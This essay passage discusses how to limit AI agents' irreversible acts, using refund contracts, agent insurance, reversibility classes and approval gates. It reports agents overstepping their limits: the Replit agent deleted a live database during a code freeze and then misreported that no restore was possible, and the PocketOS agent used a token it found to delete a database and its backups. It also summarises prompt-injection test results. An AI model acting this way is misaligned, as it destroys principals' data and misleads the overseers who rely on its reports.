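Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) is a research smart contract that holds a stablecoin payment for a lock-up period. During that time, the recipient can refund the payment or an arbiter can order a refund. The arbiter can send the money only to the recipient or to a refund address the payer chose in advance, so a dishonest arbiter cannot simply take it. When the lock-up ends, the recipient can withdraw the money without anyone's permission.

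Circle acknowledges several drawbacks. An arbiter could buy goods under another name and then approve its own refund. Customers who pay through an exchange may not have a refund address to give. Each payment needs a deposit and a later withdrawal, which cost more than a single transfer, and the money earns nothing while it is held. Like any other escrow, the contract protects only payments that go through it. For those payments, it could help with honest errors better than most escrows can, because the code does not restrict the arbiter to cases of non-delivery. An arbiter could return an obvious overpayment if its rules allowed that.

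In September 2025 Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, told the *Financial Times* that the company was considering whether some payments could be reversible. According to press reports, the idea was to keep transfers on Arc, Circle's new blockchain, final and to add a layer above them for refunds in cases such as fraud. Critics objected that a reversible stablecoin would give a company the kind of control that people use blockchains to avoid. Circle can already freeze USDC, so reversals would extend its existing control, but a routine reversal service would need staff, rules and a way for recipients to object. The USDC that agents spend through x402 still has no reversal period.

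### Paying someone else to bear the loss

If none of these safeguards stops an error, a third party can still compensate the principal, though the payment itself stands. Hua and colleagues' Agentic Risk Standard, which Lichtenberg reported on in April 2026, describes how such compensation could work. Its writers include researchers at Microsoft, Google DeepMind and two universities, but also staff of t54, the start-up that publishes it.

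The standard separates the fee for an agent's work from the money the agent handles. The fee goes into escrow, and the agent's provider receives it only if the work passes an evaluation. Escrow can't protect the money the agent handles, because the agent has to spend it before anyone can judge the result. For that money, an underwriter estimates the risk, charges a premium and may require the provider to put up collateral, which the provider loses if the job fails.

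In Hua and colleagues' example, a user, Andy, wants an agent to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars. The provider's two-dollar fee goes into escrow. The underwriter asks for a 20-cent premium and asks the provider to post one dollar in collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the agreement covers, Andy files a claim with evidence. The provider can lose its collateral, and the underwriter pays Andy's loss up to the policy limit. If the provider refuses to post collateral, Andy can override the underwriter and proceed without cover.

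Under the standard, the software also confirms that the amount and destination match the signed agreement before anyone releases the 10 dollars. This check would catch a units error made after the agreement, but not one in the agreement itself. If Andy uses an assistant agent to place the order, both the agent and either Andy or the underwriter must approve the release.

An insurer can easily specify in advance that a policy covers losses from unauthorised trades. Failures like Goodwin's example of the flight with a one-hour connection are harder to define, and an underwriter would probably refuse the claim.

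#### The price of an agent's mistakes

If the underwriter thinks that a job fails with probability p, the amount at risk is M, the collateral is D and the markup is λ, the premium is

p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

In Andy's case, a fair price without markup for the uncovered nine dollars would be 20 cents, at a failure rate of about 2.2 per cent.

The premium depends on p, the probability that the agent fails, which nobody knows. For a payment of 500 dollars with no collateral and a markup of 20 per cent, the premium should be 60 cents if the agent fails once in a thousand payments. But an agent that has completed 80 test tasks without an error, like the best models in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, could still have an error rate of up to 3.7 per cent. A cautious underwriter would assume that rate and charge 22.20 dollars. Few principals would pay this, and those who did would tend to be the ones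 who knew their agents were bad.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in such a market. They assumed an average failure rate of 15 per cent, which they did not base on real agents. When the underwriter knew each job's true risk and added no markup, 45 per cent of users bought cover and users' losses fell by 61 per cent, but the underwriter finished 1,412 dollars in debt. With a markup of 100 per cent, only 13 per cent bought cover and losses fell by 24 per cent. These loss figures exclude premiums, so they overstate how much better off users were.

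Underestimating risk was much worse for the underwriter. When it missed every sign of risk, it charged so little that 82 per cent of users bought cover, and it ended more than 67,000 dollars in debt. High uptake therefore did not show that the scheme worked. The simulation also treated job failures as independent, which makes the underwriter's results look too good, since agents that share a model can fail together.

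Hua and colleagues write that "the bottleneck is risk modeling, not settlement mechanics". Chandler Fang, the founder of t54 and a co-author of the paper, told Lichtenberg that it was a first step and that methods for estimating risk in different uses would have to follow. The specification is public, but its only published results come from the simulation. Munich Re has insured the performance of some AI models since 2018, but it can test one model on one task before it sets a price. An agent that pays strangers on the internet is harder to test, and its operator may change its model or instructions after the policy starts.

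### The Lobstar Wilde transfer under each safeguard

Lobstar Wilde meant to give away about 320 dollars' worth of tokens and sent its whole holding.

| Safeguard | Status | Effect on the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of $500 per payment | Deployed | Stops it, if the wallet can price LOBSTAR in dollars |
| Daily limit | Deployed | Stops it, on the same condition |
| Approved recipients | Deployed | Stops it, along with every correct gift to a stranger |
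| Expiring session key | Deployed | None, if the key was still valid |
| Simulation | Deployed; common format for intent proposed | Stops it only if software compares the result with the original 4 SOL |
| 24-hour delay | Deployed | Probably stops it, since Pash learned of the transfer the same day |
| Human approval above $1,000 | Deployed | Stops it, if the request shows the value and Pash reads it |
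| Signed record | Specifications published; Chang's gate proposed | Explains the error later; stops it only if software enforces the recorded amount |
| Escrow | Deployed for some purchases; other schemes in draft or testing | None, because a gift involves no delivery |
| Reversible token | Proposed | Doubtful, because the recipient sold within 15 minutes |
| Circle's refund contract | Research code | Holds the tokens, if the agent had to pay through it; return depends on the arbiter |
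| Agentic Risk Standard | Specification published; simulated only | Pays up to the policy limit, if Pash had bought cover for his own agent |

An insurer would also have had to decide what the tokens were worth. The value shown with the transaction was about eleven times the $40,000 the recipient got for them. Pash had received the tokens as a gift from strangers, so a policy that paid the listed value would have produced a large profit.

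The 500-dollar cap would have covered the agent's usual gifts, which were worth a few hundred dollars, but it would have made serious trading impossible, and Pash had also told the agent to turn 50,000 dollars into a million. A wallet can set separate limits for transfers and trades. In a trade, something of similar value should come back in the same transaction, and the wallet can check that it does. A plain transfer brings nothing back, so the wallet can limit transfers to a few hundred dollars a day and leave the agent much more room to trade.

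## Giving agents authority over other irreversible acts

Firms that limit what an agent can spend may also let it delete files, send emails, publish text and decide who can log in to a system. Some of these acts are harder to undo than a payment, while others look permanent but can be reversed. Wallet limits, delays and approvals have equivalents for these acts, but they work better for some than for others.

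### How often agents do something irreversible

The best available figures come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops Claude. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' use of Claude and estimated that 0.8 per cent of them were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 73 per cent had some human involvement.

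Claude made these ratings because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the customers' data. When the researchers checked the ratings by hand, Claude's findings of no human involvement were nearly always correct, but it sometimes reported a person's involvement when there was none. The true share with human involvement is therefore probably below 73 per cent. The researchers did not report how often a person was involved in the irreversible actions specifically.

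The 0.8 per cent figure depends heavily on what the agents were doing. Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents, and a coding agent can edit files hundreds of times in one task. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample. An agent that answers a firm's mail would take an irreversible action far more often than once in 125 calls.

Claude also scored each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, less than the 3.6 for agents that deployed bug fixes to live websites. The lower risk score is surprising because a blockchain trade is final, while a firm can usually withdraw a bad bug fix. Anthropic cannot tell whether the trades were real, so some may have been simulations. Small trades are also low-risk on average, but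 a group with a low average can still include a call that empties the wallet.

The study found that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, let the agent work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would be a mistake, and that people should be able to monitor an agent and step in.

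That is sound advice for editing code, where a person who steps in late can restore the earlier version, but it doesn't help with an email the customer has already read. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) write in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that approval after a payment or a delivered message comes too late.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. Like Pash's order to make no mistakes, the freeze evidently did not prevent the error.

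The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. He seems to have believed it, although Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, as The Stack pointed out. When he tried the rollback, it worked. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the database belonged to a demonstration app, that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, and that Replit planned to compensate him. An agent that can be this wrong about whether its own act is reversible should not decide whether that act needs approval.

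In the second case, on 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms (Hackread, *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*). The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, a programming tool, and was doing a routine job in a test environment. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, on a developer's machine and used it to instruct Railway, which hosted the database, to delete the disk that stored the data.

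The instruction also removed the backups, because Railway deletes a disk's backups along with the disk. The founder said the newest other copy was three months old. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway at first seemed unable to help but then restored the data, apparently in full. It had kept a separate snapshot for such disasters. PocketOS still had more than 30 hours of disruption, which stopped some customers from doing business at all (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*).

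If a person had deleted the disk through Railway's website, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used the API, the interface meant for programs, and Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the API deleted disks immediately. Within about a week, Railway had extended the 48-hour window to the API, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

Such a delay suits deletion much better than payment, because hardly anyone suffers if a company keeps unwanted data for two more days. The main exceptions are data the company has a legal duty to erase and secrets it needs to destroy quickly.

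PocketOS's rescue, like the rescues of lost tokens, gave other customers little to rely on. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted the tables inside a database asked for the same help. The customer was told that the cases were very different, because Railway's snapshot protects against the loss of a whole disk. An ordinary backup would have covered the mistake, but the customer had none. A backup saved the data in both of the agents' cases, but neither victim knew beforehand that it could recover the data that way.

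### What it takes to restore something exactly

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in their November preprint *Can You Undo It?*, set out three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the principal must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A mistaken USDC transfer meets only the condition about records. The ledger shows the earlier balances, but the recipient already has the money, and the principal can't move it back without the recipient's cooperation. PocketOS's deletion failed only the condition that the principal can undo the act alone, because Railway had to restore the data.

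Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort actions into five *Reversibility Classes*. They classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools.

| Class | Meaning | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | 333 | Act freely |
| R1 | The principal can restore the earlier state | 31 | Act, then notify |
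| R2 | A further step reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | 18 | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | 115 | Never act without explicit permission |

Selling the wrong shares at the market price would probably be R2, because the principal can buy them back at a small loss. A mistaken blockchain payment is R3 if the recipient is a business that might refund it, and R4 if nobody holds the key to the address.

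The paper's experiments show how much the class depends on circumstances. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the colleague's work every time. A merge that removed only the agent's change preserved the colleague's, but when both had edited the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. Stock exchanges caused similar harm in 2010, when they cancelled purchases that other firms had already relied on.

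Another experiment tested whether text typed into a browser tab comes back when the tab is closed and reopened. Text in a simple form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor did not come back in any of the three. A "close tab" tool therefore can't be classed as simply reversible or irreversible, much as deleting a Railway disk was reversible through one route but not the other.

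#### How reliable the labels are

To check the labels, Sufi rated 148 tools from a sample of 150. Only 75 of the ratings matched the draft labels, while 67 were higher (less reversible) and six were lower. The check was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and, for 139 of the tools, approved ratings that an AI had proposed in batches.

Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. Sufi's rating matched the draft for 58 of the 68 tools that the draft placed in R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in between. Sufi agreed with one of the draft's 31 "restorable" labels. A firm could therefore use the scheme with some confidence to separate harmless reads from clear disclosures, but letting an agent act without approval because its action is labeled restorable would be much riskier.

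Some of the disagreement is over what counts as an outsider finding out. Waghmare and Sufi ignore incidental notifications, such as the alert that colleagues get when a document changes. A reviewer who counts them will rate many more actions as irreversible.

#### How often people would have to approve

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded test runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where a gate based on their classes would have required a person's approval. The gate requires approval for everything classed R2 or higher. Once the agent has read data, the gate also assigns R4 to any call that can send information out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

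Testers had planted malicious instructions in 949 of the runs. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The gate would have stopped all 29, while a simpler rule that asks before every change would have stopped 18. The gate would have stopped the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. This precaution matters for honest mistakes too, because an agent can disclose a customer's details by including them in a web address or search query.

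The other 1,209 runs were ordinary tasks. They contained 8,761 calls, and the gate would have asked for approval on 1,904 of them, about 22 per cent. The simpler rule would have asked 1,895 times. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. Nobody approved or refused anything in the replay, so it cannot show whether people would have caught mistakes or begun approving requests without checking them.

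These figures are far from Anthropic's 0.8 per cent. An agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would need eight approvals on Anthropic's estimate and about 217 on the replay's. One person can read eight requests a day with care, but not 217. Much of the gap arises because many of the replayed agents were changing bookings and orders for customers, and because the gate also stops acts that someone could compensate for.

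### Messages and publication

Waghmare and Sufi place deliberately sending information to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message, because a backup restores only the sender's own files. If an agent emails one patient's test results to another patient, the clinic still has the results, but they are no longer confidential.

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from roughly 650,000 users for researchers to study. It had replaced users' names with numbers but overlooked how much people reveal about themselves in their searches, and reporters soon identified one woman from her queries. AOL removed the file within days, but others had already copied and reposted it, so AOL could not undo the release. The people who published the data had the authority to do so and made an honest mistake.

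A disclosure matters less when the owner can make the information useless. When an agent publishes the key to a wallet, as Owockibot did, its principal can move the money to a new address if nobody has taken it yet. A firm can also cancel a leaked password, but it cannot change a patient's leaked medical history.

Effective safeguards must therefore act before delivery. An agent can draft a message for a person to send, or outgoing messages can wait in a queue for an hour. A list of approved recipients prevents messages to strangers, but it doesn't stop an agent from attaching the wrong file to a message to an approved customer. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that goes further. An accidental leak requires both reading private data and sending it, so the system doesn't let any one process do both.

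### Access, machines and medicine

Granting access is reversible only until someone uses it. If an agent gives a contractor access to the payroll folder by mistake, an administrator can withdraw the permission in seconds but cannot undo what the contractor has already read or copied. Access also makes later errors possible. PocketOS's token had been on the developer's machine for some time before the agent found it, and the founder says he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete disks. An expiry date and a narrow purpose limit how such a token can be used, as a session key does for a wallet.

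Physical acts vary even more in how reversible they are. A warehouse robot can move a misplaced box back, but a laboratory robot cannot separate chemicals it has mixed by mistake. In Anthropic's sample, calls that moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals averaged 4.8 for risk and only 2.9 for autonomy, so the people who set up those agents seem to have limited their independence. Some of these calls may have been tests.

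In medicine, a misplaced decimal point can make a dose ten times the right amount. Infusion pumps that block doses above a preset maximum are a close equivalent of a loss cap. Some mistakes can also be undone. Naloxone can reverse a morphine overdose within minutes, but it may wear off before the morphine does, and it cannot repair the damage if the patient has gone too long without oxygen. The window for undoing the mistake is a few minutes long, so someone has to be watching the patient.

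### The less reversible the act, the less autonomy

Together, these cases suggest that an agent should have less autonomy the less reversible the act is. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) separates autonomy from reversibility. Autonomy is how much the agent does without a person, which the designer decides. Reversibility depends on the act itself, so requiring a manager's approval gives the manager a chance to stop a payment but does not make the payment any more reversible.

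A designer can give an agent more autonomy by making its actions reversible. In Safin and Balta's example, an agent in a public office writes pending case notes, which a caseworker can correct before they enter the official record. The agent can work without supervision because its notes are not final when it writes them.

The system that Eisenach and colleagues describe applies a version of the rule automatically. Its agents act without asking when the software can undo the result, such as a logged file edit, or when a permission already limits what the act can affect. For anything else, the agent first discusses the step with a second model, which has no tools, to look for a reversible way to do the same work. If there isn't one, a person decides after seeing a description of the effect instead of the computer command.

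Leaving the agent to decide which steps need approval would be a poor substitute for a fixed policy. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that training and testing teach agents to go ahead when they should stop, because an agent that correctly guesses a missing detail scores as well as one that checks. In one of their examples, an agent dismisses an employee after a manager asks only for advice about poor performance. They want a fixed policy, tied to particular tools, to determine which steps need explicit approval.

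#### Severity

Reversibility alone is a poor guide to how bad an error would be. PocketOS recovered its data, but its customers still lost more than a day of business. Waghmare and Sufi accept this and do not present their classes as a substitute for judging severity. Ghanem, writing about security software, lists consequence and reversibility as separate criteria for autonomy, along with urgency, how easily someone can verify the result, and exposure to attackers.

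Under the cost formula for payments, an error costs what the principal fails to recover plus the cost of recovery. An agent should have little autonomy over an act when that total could be large. An act that someone can reverse after two days of disruption may need more supervision than an irreversible 25-cent payment.

#### Trivial acts

Most irreversible acts are trivial, such as sending an email to confirm a restaurant booking. Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy would still require an agent to get permission for that email because it delivers information to an outsider. A firm may lower the class of some acts if it records a reason, but it may not lower the class of a disclosure.

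That is too strict for a firm whose agent answers customers all day. The policy allows a budget approved in advance only for R2, but one would suit small irreversible acts too. The firm could let the agent send 200 emails a day to existing customers, with no attachments and no data about anyone else. A wallet cap works this way, and Eisenach and colleagues similarly let an agent send an irreversible web request whose reach they have limited.

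A rule based on severity alone would also interrupt people less. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, asking only about high-severity actions cut the requests in ordinary runs from 1,904 to 1,087. But it would have stopped only nine of the 29 attacks, so a firm that ignores reversibility altogether gives up protection in exchange for fewer interruptions.

#### When waiting is irreversible

Sometimes an agent causes damage by acting too late. Some blockchain services lend money against a deposit and sell the deposit if it loses too much value, which is called *liquidation*. Suppose an agent manages a loan of 7,000 USDC backed by ether worth 10,000 dollars, and the contract allows liquidation once the loan exceeds 80 per cent of the deposit's value. That happens if the deposit loses more than 12.5 per cent of its value and falls below 8,750 dollars. Anyone may then repay half of the loan, 3,500 dollars,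 and take ether worth 5 per cent more than they repaid.

If the price of ether falls at 3 a.m. and the agent has to wait until morning for permission to add 1,000 dollars of ether to the deposit, the irreversible liquidation costs its principal 175 dollars and leaves the principal with less ether if the price recovers.

The rule still gives the right answer here if the principal applies it to both choices. Adding to the deposit is close to reversible, because the ether still belongs to the principal, who can withdraw it after repaying the loan. The agent can therefore have standing permission to add up to 1,000 dollars, but not to send ether to anyone else. If the price keeps falling, the principal may also lose some of the extra deposit, which is a reason to set a limit.

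Cases are harder when acting and waiting both have permanent consequences and there is no time to ask a person. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock without anyone's approval. Sometimes the shock is unnecessary and painful, but a patient whose heart has stopped pumping will die within minutes without one. Doctors accept this autonomy because the device does only one thing, and trials have measured how often it does so correctly. Few general-purpose agents have a comparable record for any single action.

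### Where the comparison with payments fails

A wallet that holds 5,000 dollars can lose at most 5,000 dollars, so a principal who can afford that loss can let an agent use it without knowing the agent's error rate. Access to a mailbox or a medical database has no comparable limit on the harm. One email can contain the records of 10,000 patients, and the harm depends on who reads it. The closest equivalent to a low balance is narrow access, such as to one patient's record at a time.

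The ledger also shows how much money left, when, and which address received it. After a disclosure, often nobody knows who has a copy. AOL could count how many people's searches it had published but not how many people had downloaded the data. A firm may not even learn of a disclosure, and then it can't estimate its agent's error rate from experience, however long the agent has worked.

Money can also make up for a lost payment. A principal who loses 500 dollars and later receives 500 dollars from an insurer is about as well off as before. Courts award money for injuries because they have nothing better to offer, but hardly anyone would say money fully makes up for a lost hand. An expected-cost calculation still needs a figure for the hand, and a person has to choose it. Ten errors in 10,000 is a respectable record for an agent making payments of a few dollars, but it would be alarming for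 one giving doses of morphine.

Finally, the loss often falls on someone other than the agent's principal. When an agent overpays, the principal usually bears the cost, so it has reason to choose the agent carefully. When an agent sends out a patient's records or gives a patient the wrong drug, it harms someone who had no part in choosing the agent or setting its limits. Private incentives can lead a principal to spend too much on preventing mistaken payments, but they encourage it to spend too little on preventing disclosures and injuries unless the law makes it pay for the harm.

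The person harmed may also have no way to challenge the action. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents, looking for the parts of a system that make it accountable. Forty clearly described how agents use tools, but only two clearly explained how to recover from a wrong action, and only one clearly explained how someone could challenge it. They chose documents rich in technical detail, not a representative sample. Firms may also have procedures that they don't publish, but a patient would have to find out about such a procedure before using it.
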